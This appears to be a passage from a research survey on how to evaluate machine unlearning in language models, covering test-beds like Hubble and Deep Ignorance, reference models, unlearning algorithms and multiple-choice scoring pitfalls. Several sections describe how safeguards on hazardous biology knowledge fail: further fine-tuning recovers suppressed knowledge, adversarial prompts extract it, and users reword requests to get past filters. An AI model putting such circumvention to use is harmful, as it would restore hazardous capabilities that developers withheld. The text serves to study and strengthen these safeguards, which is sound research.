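TOFU's reference differs from the original model only in its fine-tuning. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the equivalent for pretraining in a suite of fully open models. Its eight core models form four pairs, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and amount of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens). The standard model in each pair learned from ordinary English web text, and the perturbed model learned from the same text in nearly the same order, with extra passages inserted.

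The inserted passages include extracts from books, court cases, chat logs, benchmark questions and invented biographies. In one biography, Dora Sloan was born in Phoenix, Arizona, on 15 May 1968 and is a competitive diver. Wei and colleagues prepared the training data as follows:

1. They deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the passages, fewer than 0.002% of the total, so that the standard model would not learn the passages by accident.
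2. They decided at random how many copies of each passage to insert: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. Smaller collections used fewer of these levels, and fewer passages got the high counts.
3. For each copy they picked a stretch of training text, put the passage between two documents and cut the stretch back to its original length without cutting the passage.

The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller body of text and 0.016% of the larger one. The perturbed models did no worse than the standard ones on general benchmarks, so a researcher can attribute differences on the inserted passages mostly to the insertions. Randomising the number of copies matters because texts that appear often on the web tend to differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

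Whether a model has anything to unlearn depends on how many times a passage was inserted into its training data, and when. Wei and colleagues tested how well the largest perturbed model's loss, which is low on text the model predicts well, separates inserted biographies from ones left out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the score was 0.54 for biographies inserted once, 0.90 for those inserted 16 times and 1.0 for those inserted 64 times. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, 1B models had forgotten them by the end, so an unlearning experiment on those passages would seem to succeed before anyone ran an algorithm.

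Wei and colleagues ran their own unlearning experiment on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. They used book passages to test the removal of copyrighted text and biographies to test the removal of personal information, and divided the texts into three sets.

| Set | Perturbed model | Standard model | Aim of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Never saw these texts | Never saw them | No change |
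| Unlearn | Saw each one 256 times | Never saw them | Score like the standard model |
| Keep | Saw each one 256 times | Never saw them | Score like the perturbed model |

The Unlearn and Keep texts come from the same collections and had the same number of copies. An algorithm therefore has to remove some people's details while leaving those of very similar people intact, and can't succeed by making the model worse at biographies in general.

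Wei and colleagues ran RMU, Representation Rerouting, and SatImp (Saturation-Importance, a 2025 method) at many settings each. Representation Rerouting pushes the model's activations on forget-set text away from their original values. They used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. For books, they measured the average log-probability per token. For biographies, they measured how often the model chose the correct detail given the earlier part of the biography.

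No algorithm reached the desired point, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the model towards the standard model's scores on the Unlearn texts, but they also lowered its scores on the Keep texts. Using general Wikipedia text as the retain set may not have protected biographies, but this is unlikely to explain all the damage. Wei and colleagues saw the same general pattern when they used the Keep texts themselves as the retain set, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse. A better retain set might still help.

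Wei and colleagues built the desired point by combining the standard model's score on the Unlearn texts with the perturbed model's scores elsewhere, so no single trained model produced it. The standard model could not serve as the reference by itself because it had seen neither the Unlearn texts nor the Keep texts. A strict reference would have required pretraining another 8B model on everything except the Unlearn texts.

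This is a reasonable shortcut for comparing scores, but it works less well for relearning tests. The invented biographies share a template, which the perturbed model learned from hundreds of copies, so even after perfect unlearning it might learn a new biography faster than the standard model. Fast relearning would then be poor evidence that the old facts had survived. To avoid this problem, a researcher could train one copy of the unlearned model further on Unseen biographies and another copy by the same amount on Unlearn ones, then compare how quickly each learns the details. Because the biographies the model originally saw were chosen at random, a clear advantage for the Unlearn ones would suggest that traces of the old facts remained.

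Other researchers have begun to use Hubble as a test-bed. *SHRED* (2026) proposes an unlearning algorithm that needs no retain set and evaluates it on Hubble's biographies and book passages, as well as on TOFU, MUSE and RWKU. The paper treats a model trained without the forget set as the target.

Hubble's results may not apply to the people most likely to ask for erasure. The texts to unlearn appeared 256 times each, whereas a private person may appear in only a handful of documents. Wei and colleagues reasonably chose repeated texts, since a model barely memorizes a text that appears once in its training data. Repeating the experiment with texts that appear 16 times would be a useful middle case. The largest Hubble models were also trained on far less text than commercial ones (Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens).

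### Deep Ignorance: leaving a subject out

Invented biographies are easy to add to training data, but documents on a hazardous subject are already in it, and someone has to find and remove them. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, did this for the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They were studying pretraining data filtering as an alternative safeguard to unlearning, but their work also produced matched models trained with and without those documents.

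The filter had to sort through more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, so it starts with a keyword search, which takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract about 6,000 terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Just over 90% of documents passed the keyword search and stayed in the training data. Documents containing two or more of the terms could go on to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples to separate the target material from ordinary biology and general text. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train a model.

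All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a separate phase with more instructional and specialist text. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the strong filter, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the last one. For the weak filter, they did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the last phase, where they removed 4.96%. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

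The baseline scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, but always picking the longest option gives 46%, so the score is weak evidence that the model knew the biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two tests that are less open to such shortcuts. For the first, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they took 1,076 questions and, without ever showing the model the options together, measured the probability of each answer separately and counted the most probable as the model's choice.

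The filtered models scored at about chance on the separate-answer test and matched the baseline on general benchmarks outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues also compared them with versions of the baseline modified by circuit breaking, which Wei and colleagues call Representation Rerouting. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the separate-answer test. O'Brien and colleagues treat the lower score as better in each case, which is sensible when comparing safeguards. If the filtered model is the reference instead, the circuit-broken models scored slightly too low on the multiple-choice questions and slightly too high on the separate-answer test. The differences are small, but a researcher looking only for the lowest multiple-choice score would have missed them.

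Further training separated the models much more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues trained each on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and tracked accuracy on the biology questions. They estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Because the papers in the forget set cover the target subject, some of the recovery in any model could be new learning.

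O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem in a companion experiment by giving the models the same kind of further training on general Wikipedia text, which has little to do with the target. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their biology scores, but the filtered models did not improve. Most of the recovered knowledge must therefore have been in the circuit-broken weights all along. Without the filtered models for comparison, the recovery could have been explained by extra training making any model better at multiple-choice questions.

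O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, expecting them to do worse on WMDP, but scores often rose. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score after further training therefore does not always mean that a model has regained knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about what their main result means for safety. They say 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, but they didn't test this on genuinely hazardous material.

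The filtered models could still use the material when it was in the prompt. With the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget set, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced performance on this test, even when applied to a filtered model. No combination of safeguards held up when O'Brien and colleagues both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

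A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it from a supplied text, so such answers do not show that knowledge remains in an unlearned model's weights. An unlearned model can also match the reference perfectly and still help someone who has the right documents. Removing the ability to use such documents is a different goal from removing stored knowledge, and a test-bed should score the two separately.

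### Using the filtered and unfiltered models as a test-bed

O'Brien and colleagues note that their models could serve as a test-bed for unlearning. A researcher would run an unlearning algorithm on the unfiltered model, then compare the result with a filtered model on the WMDP questions, on ordinary biology, and on how quickly each picks up the missing material when given the same further training. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the description published with the unfiltered model, lists unlearning among the intended uses. The collection has 18 models, with 101 intermediate checkpoints from the main phase of training and 11 from the last, so researchers can also study how the unfiltered model learned the material.

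Published unlearning studies that use the pair this way are hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues come close when they compare filtering with circuit breaking, but they treat filtering as a competing method rather than as the target to match. *DETER* (2026) similarly compares filtering alone with RMU and with suppression during pretraining, at several model sizes.

The pair has some drawbacks as a test-bed. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to leaving anything in, and a keyword search that drops more than 8% of documents will also drop plenty of harmless biology. The filtered model may therefore be worse than necessary at knowledge near the boundary of the subject, and an unlearning algorithm shouldn't get credit for copying that loss. Having both a strong and a weak filter helps a little. If an algorithm looks good against one reference and bad against the other, the result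 depends on where the subject's boundary was set. But the two share the same filter for the main phase, so they differ less than the labels "strong" and "weak" suggest.

O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the documents they filtered out, as a precaution. Researchers who want to unlearn the subject would probably use the WMDP papers as their forget set, although these are only a sample of what the filter removed.

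### How far the reference can be trusted

Papers on unlearning often call the retrained model a gold standard. Khan and colleagues reject the term for their own reference. They point out that the retain set may contain information about the forget set, that the reference depends on one way of training, and that other models trained on the retain set would be equally valid references.

Their data has a simple case of the overlap. MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 distinct questions, so a random division into a forget set and a retain set leaves about half of the forget questions in the retain set too. The reference model then learns many answers it isn't supposed to know, and an algorithm that removes almost nothing can appear to match it. Removing duplicates fixes this, but retained text can also imply a fact without repeating it. In Hubble, Wei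 and colleagues chose invented people's names to suit their nationalities, so a model could guess a person's nationality from the name alone, but not their random identification number. A reference model would therefore do better on some details than on others, and a test-bed should report each kind separately.

Such guesses matter little for a privacy request, but when the knowledge is hazardous, they can make the reference model unsafe to imitate. Researchers should therefore test the reference model for the hazardous capability before using it as a target.

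Diffuse capabilities are harder still, because nobody can list every document that helps a model understand virology the way one can list every document that mentions an invented author. Any filter will miss some and remove others it should have kept. O'Brien and colleagues use WMDP as the target rather than trying to settle where the hazardous subject ends. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Models from an earlier project whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful material did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones in their tests.

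A reference model doesn't have to be perfectly ignorant of the material to be useful. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance were almost certainly trained on some text relevant to virology. Comparing them with circuit-broken models still showed that circuit breaking had left knowledge in the weights, because the two behaved so differently after the same training. An imperfect reference can expose a large failure, but it is much less suited to certifying a success, since an unlearned model could match it on everything measured while both kept the same knowledge.

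Whether an unlearned model looks closer to the reference also depends on what one compares. Khan and colleagues made 234 unlearned models and examined the 170 that still worked properly on retained questions. Of these, 132 were closer to the reference than the original model was in their scores on the forget and retain sets, but 159 were further from it in their internal activations. This could mean that most of the algorithms changed the models' answers without undoing the internal effects of training. The internal difference could also be partly harmless, because two models trained without the target might differ internally too. One reference model can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much such models vary.

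### Several reference models, and what they cost

The formal definition of unlearning compares distributions of models, but TOFU uses only one reference model per comparison. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio partly because raw probabilities can differ between two reference models trained with different random seeds. They also show that Llama-2-7B and Phi, a smaller model, have very similar truth ratios after fine-tuning on the same retain set, with a p-value of 0.90. But they measured this on the retain set, which both models had learned. The more relevant check would compare two reference models on the forget set, which neither had seen. If such pairs often had p-values below 0.05, an unlearned model could fail the test for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

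Researchers who work with small image classifiers can afford to train many references. Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, provide at least 100 for each forget set. They use a measure called KLoM, from *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), which works on one image at a time. If a model gives the correct label a probability *p*, its margin on that image is

*φ* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

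One calculates this margin for 100 reference models and for 100 unlearned models, which come from running the algorithm on 100 separately trained originals. Each group gives a histogram, and KLoM measures how far apart the histograms are:

KLoM(*x*) = *D*(*H*(reference models) ‖ *H*(unlearned models)),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two histograms are identical. Averaging over the forget set shows whether the algorithm removed enough, and averaging over the retain set shows what it damaged. An algorithm can't do well by making its models answer at random, because the reference models don't answer at random.

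Rinberg and colleagues propose extending KLoM to language models. One would feed each model a passage, calculate its margin on the correct next token at every position, and average the resulting divergences. This would show much more than whether a model picks the right option. They have yet to provide the 100 language models this would require, and training that many from scratch would take an enormous amount of compute.

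Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU-hours to train Hubble's 21 models and run the experiments on them. If training compute grows in proportion to parameters times tokens, each 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens accounts for roughly 60,000 of those hours. A hundred reference models of that size would take about six million GPU-hours, and KLoM would also need a hundred original models to unlearn. Maini and colleagues ruled out a similar design as infeasible for language models. It came from a 2023 unlearning competition and called for more than 500 copies of a model.

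Hubble's design saves some of this compute. The standard model saw none of the inserted texts, so it can serve as an approximate reference for any forget set drawn from them. But Hubble provides only one standard training run for each model size and amount of training text.

A smaller ensemble would still help. Suppose a researcher has 19 reference models and one unlearned model, and measures each model's average distance from the other 19. If the unlearned model came from the same distribution as the references, it would have a 5% chance of having the largest average distance. With only four references, that chance rises to 20%, which is too high to conclude that the algorithm failed. Four references would still show roughly how much retrained models vary.

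Researchers can realistically train nineteen reference models for TOFU, where each takes only a short fine-tuning run, and perhaps for models much smaller than Hubble's. For 8B models pretrained from scratch, they will mostly have to work with one. They can trust large differences from that reference, such as the recovery of circuit-broken models after training on Wikipedia text, but have little basis for interpreting small ones.

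## Running the unlearning algorithms on equal terms

Once a test-bed has a model, a target and some kind of reference, someone has to run the algorithms on it, and choices made at this stage can decide which one wins. Most of the algorithms fine-tune the original model with a loss of the same form, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

*L* = *L*(forget) + *λ* · *L*(retain).

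The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the second falls as it does better on the retain set. The weight *λ* sets how much the second term counts. The algorithms differ mainly in the first term.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the forget-set text *y* after the prompt *x*, the loss is

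*L*(GA) = average over the forget set of log *p*(*y* | *x*).

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds the usual training loss on the retain set:

*L*(GradDiff) = *L*(GA) − *λ* · average over the retain set of log *p*(*y* | *x*).

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering this loss long after the model has stopped producing the text. *Distinguishable Deletion* points out that the loss also doesn't specify which tokens should gain the probability that the forget-set tokens lose, so the model often ends up writing gibberish. Such a model passes any test that only checks whether it no longer gives the right answer.

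*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers NPO as a "drop-in fix" for gradient ascent. It adapts a method for training chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO has no preferred answers and treats every forget-set text as rejected. Let *p*₀ be the original model's probability and *r* = *p*(*y* | *x*)/*p*₀(*y* | *x*). Then

*L*(NPO) = average over the forget set of (2/*β*) · log(1 + *r*^*β*).

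This loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the lower bound with making NPO more stable. Differentiating the loss shows why. NPO changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push from each text by

*w* = 2*r*^*β*/(1 + *r*^*β*).

At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the text becomes less probable, *w* shrinks towards zero and the update weakens.

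How soon the push fades depends on *β*. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO turns into gradient ascent as *β* approaches zero, and some values in use are small enough for this to matter. For a 20-token answer with *β* at 0.1, the push has halved once each token's probability falls to about 58% of its original value. With *β* at 0.01, each probability must fall to 0.4% before the push halves. Fan and colleagues searched between these two values, so results for "NPO" are hard to compare unless the paper also gives *β*.

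SimNPO leaves out the original model and divides by the length of the text, |*y*|. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, give its forget term as

*L*(SimNPO) = average over the forget set of −(2/*β*) · log *σ*(−(*β*/|*y*|) · log *p*(*y* | *x*) − *δ*),

where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)) and *δ* is a constant. NPO starts with the same weight on every text, including texts the model never knew. SimNPO puts more weight on texts that the model still predicts well, after allowing for their length.

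NPO can still break a model. Fan and colleagues used it to unlearn WMDP's biology from Llama-3-8B, and accuracy fell to 28%, close to chance. When they let the model answer one of the questions freely, it repeated "@nate". Across the test, it gave the letters A to D almost identical low scores and meaningless tokens high scores. A multiple-choice test counts only the highest-scoring letter, so a broken model and one that only lacks the knowledge can both score near chance.

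### RMU

RMU works on the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. Write *M*(*x*) for the activations at a chosen layer, *M*₀(*x*) for the original model's, *u* for a random vector and *c* for a number that sets its size. The loss is

*L*(RMU) = average over the forget set of ‖*M*(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* · average over the retain set of ‖*M*(*x*) − *M*₀(*x*)‖².

The first term steers the activations, and the second limits the side effects. To save memory, Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. The other layers are therefore identical to the original model's, so any knowledge stored in them is still there. RMU relies on the scrambled activations to stop the model from using that knowledge.

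In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues steered the model along a direction meant to represent ignorance. They computed it by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a subject from those for "You are a novice at" it. This lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 29.3%, compared with 31.2% for the random vector on a revised set of questions. Since the random vector worked about as well, the low scores probably come from disrupting the model rather than from making it resemble a novice.

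RMU can therefore pass a multiple-choice test of unlearning without removing the knowledge. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, it kept the scores of the four answer letters near their original range but changed their order. Linear probes can miss the knowledge too, because from the chosen layer onwards they read activations that RMU has scrambled. A comparison with a reference model's activations is more likely to reveal the scrambling, since a model that had never been trained on virology would not be expected to produce the random vector that RMU steers activations towards.

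### Refusals and ELM

Another approach gives the model something to write instead. The simplest version, known as IDK, trains it to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know":

*L*(IDK) = average over the forget set of −log *p*("I don't know" | *x*).

ELM, short for erasing via language modelling, has a subtler target. As Fan and colleagues describe it, ELM trains the model to match what the original model outputs after a prefix such as "As a novice in bioweapons". In outline, its forget term is

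*L*(ELM) = average over the forget set of *D*(*p*₀(· | prefix, *x*), *p*(· | *x*)),

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. This should do less damage to the model's writing than gradient ascent, because the target is itself ordinary text. But the target comes from a model that knows the subject and is playing someone who doesn't, so the unlearned model may only learn to play the same part.

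Fan and colleagues classify ELM as a refusal method because it steers the model towards responses they call "refusal-like". Such a model would pass a test that counts every refusal as forgetting. But the refusal methods lowered accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions less than the other methods did. ELM also had almost no resistance to adversarial prompts, which suggests that much of the knowledge could still be extracted.

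### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on outputs can remove knowledge even under ideal conditions. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two models' predictions almost matched. No real unlearning algorithm would get this close to the reference model, because it would have no such model to copy.

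Yet when Lee and colleagues trained both models further on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from its old weights. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the target.

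This suggests a way to make other algorithms work better. Lee and colleagues first unlearn the target with an ordinary algorithm, then train a new model, the student, to copy the unlearned one, the teacher:

*L*(distil) = average over general training text of KL(*p*(teacher) ‖ *p*(student)),

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The student copies the teacher's behaviour but doesn't inherit its weights. In both settings, students relearned the target much more slowly than their teachers did.

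Training a new model from scratch is expensive. UNDO, a cheaper version, damages the teacher's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The student starts from

*θ* = (1 − *α*) · *θ*(teacher) + *α* · *β* · *N*,

where *N* is random noise. Setting *α* to 0 changes nothing, and setting both *α* and *β* to 1 gives a random start. More damage removes more of the target but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO withstood relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

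The student also copies the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A teacher trained to spread its probability evenly on forget-set text scored 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning. A distilled model can do well on a relearning test and still be poor overall, so it should be tested for retained knowledge like the others. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also helps on WMDP, but the comparison with perfect filtering comes from the small models.

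### What to hold equal

**Data.** The retain set can affect the result as much as the algorithm does. Li and colleagues found that RMU did better with general Wikipedia text than with harmless biology text. Every algorithm should get the same retain set, or each should run with several. Fan and colleagues gave all twelve of their algorithms the same Wikipedia text, but other data differed. Refusal methods need questions to refuse, so GPT-4o rewrote the forget set for them as questions and answers, which brought it closer to the form of the test. One variant of NPO used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, during unlearning, and GSM8K was also one of the tests of general ability. Neither choice is unreasonable, but both could help those algorithms.

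Fan and colleagues searched over hyperparameters for some algorithms and took the hyperparameters for others from an earlier paper. Dorna and colleagues treated the algorithms more evenly, allowing 27 trials for each on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, although some of the grids they list have fewer than 27 combinations.

| Algorithm | Settings varied | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 5 learning rates, 4 retain weights | 20 |
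| NPO | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of *β* | 27 |
| SimNPO | 3 learning rates, 2 values for each of 3 other settings | 24 |
| RMU | 3 learning rates, 3 steering strengths, 3 layers | 27 |

Giving each algorithm the same number of trials doesn't guarantee that their hyperparameters are searched equally thoroughly. RMU's grid leaves out the retain weight, which may partly explain why RMU lost more general ability than the other algorithms in this comparison.

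The researcher also needs a rule for picking the best trial. Dorna and colleagues averaged a score for forgetting with one for usefulness and left out any measure that needs a reference model, because a developer unlearning a real model wouldn't have one. They consider it acceptable to tune on the forget set, since that is what the developer wants to erase. This makes sense for TOFU, but a search tuned on the WMDP questions could find settings that suppress those answers and little else.

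**Stopping rule.** Fan and colleagues stopped after 125 steps of four texts each. A fixed number of steps is simple, but one step at a high learning rate can do as much as several at a low one. *Distinguishable Deletion* tracked GradDiff on TOFU and found that it removed too little at first and too much later, so GradDiff's result depends heavily on when it is stopped. Dorna and colleagues argue for stopping once the model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. If the test-bed has a reference model, researchers can do this by stopping when the forget score reaches the reference model's. Otherwise, they can stop when general ability has fallen by an agreed amount. Stopping at chance accuracy would favour algorithms that overshoot. Researchers should fix the rule before they see the test results.

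**Compute.** Fan and colleagues' runs used 500 forget-set texts each, while UNDO at its strongest needs most of the compute of a full retraining. Maini and colleagues' requirement for TOFU, that the unlearning budget grow only with the size of the forget set, would exclude UNDO. UNDO is still worth including, because a developer about to release weights may well accept that much compute. It is fairer to compare algorithms within a few bands of compute and to count the search as well as the final run. Dorna and colleagues report a turnaround of 15 minutes for their 1B model, so 27 trials take about seven hours.

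Results vary with the random seed, which sets the order of the data and, for RMU, the random vector. Picking the best of many trials therefore inflates an algorithm's score. If the settings made no difference and scores varied only by chance, with standard deviation *s*, the best of 27 trials would still be expected to score about 2*s* above the average, while an algorithm run once at its default settings would gain nothing. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds, and reporting only those runs, removes this advantage. With five seeds for each of two algorithms, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.63*s*, so a gap smaller than *s* would remain doubtful.

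### Choosing a point on the forget–retain curve

Almost every algorithm has a setting that trades forgetting against retention, usually the retain weight or the number of steps. Running the algorithm at many values of this setting gives a curve of that trade-off. A results table usually shows only one point from each curve, so someone free to choose the points can often decide which algorithm looks best.

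In an invented example, a model starts at 64% on WMDP's biology questions and 58% on MMLU. At gentle settings, algorithm A lowers WMDP to 45% and algorithm B lowers it to 52%, and both leave MMLU at 57%. At harsh settings, both lower WMDP to 27%, but A leaves MMLU at 48% and B leaves it at 54%. A paper could defend either of two rules without mentioning the other, but A wins if the rule is to lose no more than one point on MMLU, and B wins if the rule is to bring WMDP below 30%.

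In Fan and colleagues' results, WMDP accuracy was almost the same after NPO and RMU, at 28% and 27%, but MMLU accuracy was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. RMU was clearly better at these settings, but a gentler NPO run might have kept much more of the model's general ability for slightly less forgetting. A single result for each algorithm doesn't show how much more.

Reporting the whole curve takes this choice away from the author. For each level of retention *u*, one plots

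*f*(*u*) = the lowest forget score among all runs with a retain score of at least *u*.

If one algorithm's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is better however the reader weighs forgetting against retained ability. If the curves cross, the reader can see where. Li and colleagues plotted WMDP against MMLU for a whole search with the early version of RMU and three older algorithms, which supports their claim better than a single row of scores would. Each algorithm still needs the same number of runs, because an extra run can lower *f*(*u*) but never raise it.

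If there is a reference model, it should appear on the same plot, and an algorithm's closeness to it then matters more than having the lowest curve. When the forget score comes from ordinary questions, the plot also can't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Lee and colleagues instead plot the forget score after further training on the forget set, which is much more informative for released weights.

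### OpenUnlearning

Until recently, researchers who wanted to make such comparisons had to rewrite much of the code for each benchmark. Dorna and colleagues list some of the consequences. RMU's developers had implemented it only for WMDP, and TOFU and MUSE used different formulations of NPO. None of the three benchmarks included UNDIAL, an algorithm that trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of forget-set tokens. TOFU, unlike MUSE, had no membership inference tests.

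OpenUnlearning is a shared software library meant to fix this. A researcher writes an algorithm once, adds a configuration file with its settings, and can then run it on each benchmark with a single command. The library began in March 2025 with TOFU and MUSE, and Dorna and colleagues added WMDP later. The second version of their paper counts nine algorithms:

- gradient ascent and GradDiff
- NPO and SimNPO
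- RMU and UNDIAL
- two versions of "I don't know" training
- AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible false answers

It also lists 16 measures of unlearning and three stress tests: relearning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and probing of internal activations. In later slides for the NeurIPS conference, Dorna and colleagues list 13 algorithms. Because the library's contents keep changing, papers that use it should state the version.

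The library also changes the benchmarks somewhat. TOFU originally tested a model on the questions it was trained on, so Dorna and colleagues test on paraphrases instead. They also replaced its older starting models with Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Scores from OpenUnlearning are therefore not directly comparable with those in the original TOFU paper. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 trained models so that others can check results without repeating the training.

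Shared code removes accidental differences between implementations, but researchers still have to choose the search, the stopping rule and the way of combining scores. These choices can greatly affect the results. GradDiff, for example, came last of eight algorithms in one of Dorna and colleagues' rankings and first in another. The nine algorithms don't include ELM or distillation, so researchers will have to add those to compare all the families here.

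### Prompts and filters as baselines

The easiest way to make a model appear to forget a subject, without changing its weights, is to instruct it in the prompt not to discuss the subject or to put a filter in front of it. *Distinguishable Deletion* describes these methods with one rule. A scoring function *s*(*x*) estimates how likely a prompt *x* is to concern the forbidden subject. If *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*, the system replaces the prompt with a harmless version. Otherwise, it passes the prompt on unchanged.

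For a hosted service, a filter is a serious alternative to unlearning. The model answers prompts below the threshold exactly as before, so users lose answers about neighbouring subjects only when the filter blocks a harmless question by mistake. Varying *τ* gives a forget–retain curve that should be plotted with the others. An unlearning algorithm that damages the model and still leaks more than a filter isn't worth using on its own in such a service. However, users can reword requests to get past a filter, and Dorna and colleagues argue that prompt-based methods scale badly as removal requests accumulate.

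These baselines offer no protection once weights are released, because the download includes neither the instruction nor the filter. They are still worth running in a test-bed for open-weight models, as a check on the tests themselves. Adding an instruction removes no knowledge from a model, so a test that such a model passes can't show that an algorithm has removed knowledge.

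## Testing by questions what was forgotten and what else was lost

Asking an unlearned model questions is the quickest way to evaluate it, and most published results rely almost entirely on this method. The questions need to test whether the model has lost the target knowledge and whether it has also lost harmless knowledge. The results can be misleading about both. A model may still retain a fact that it fails to give in one question format, and its average score may barely change even if it has lost much of ordinary microbiology.

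### Reading a multiple-choice score

A model whose score falls to 25% on a four-option test may no longer know the answers and be guessing. It may also be broken, as in Fan and colleagues' NPO run, or it may give the same letter every time, so that its score is the share of questions for which that letter is right.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) unlearned biology from Llama-3-8B and then placed other questions, with their answers, before each WMDP question. The SimNPO model scored 24.67% with three different sets of preceding questions, and the RMU model scored 24.67% with two. Each score is 314 right answers out of 1,273. Independent guessing would almost never give the same total five times, so the models may have been choosing the same letter for every question. A test-bed can detect this by counting how often the model picks each letter,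 and by shuffling the options and asking again.

Scores well below 25% are suspicious for a different reason. Guessing on *n* questions gives 25% on average, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 · 0.75/*n*),

which is 1.2 percentage points for WMDP's biology questions. A score of 15% is therefore very unlikely to be an accident. To do that badly, the model needs some information about which answers are right. Suppose it recognises a fraction *m* of the right answers, never picks them, and guesses on the other questions. Its accuracy is then

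*a* = (1 − *m*)/4, so *m* = 1 − 4*a*,

and a score of 15% implies that it recognises about 40% of the answers. The same model could land on 25% by picking the right answer to a quarter of the questions it recognises, so a score at chance doesn't rule out avoidance either. On a test of only 100 questions the standard deviation is 4.3 points, and a score of 17% may just be bad luck.

The probabilities a model gives to possible answers can reveal knowledge that its chosen answers do not. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that researchers at Anthropic examined 23 models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity. Standard tests suggested that the knowledge had almost gone, yet 14 of the models still gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones on most of the questions they had known before. The researchers also restored some of the knowledge by changing the behaviour of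 a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000. Since so few neurons can hardly hold a whole subject, most of the restored knowledge must have remained elsewhere in the model. In some models the unlearning had stopped the right answer from forming, and in others it had suppressed the answer in the last stages of processing.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Free-form questions show what a user would see. Fan and colleagues gave the WMDP biology questions to models from all twelve of their algorithms in both formats. They scored the written answers by entailment, which measures whether an answer agrees in substance with the original model's. Each prompt began with a few examples in the desired format, so that an unlearned model wouldn't score lower because of its style.

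Some models with the same multiple-choice accuracy had very different entailment scores. The gradient-ascent family, which includes NPO and SimNPO, generally did best at forgetting in both formats. But a model that writes gibberish also gets a low entailment score, because gibberish doesn't agree with any reference answer. Someone therefore has to read the answers, or at least sort them into correct, wrong but sensible, refused, and meaningless. A model that never learned the subject should mostly give wrong but sensible answers.

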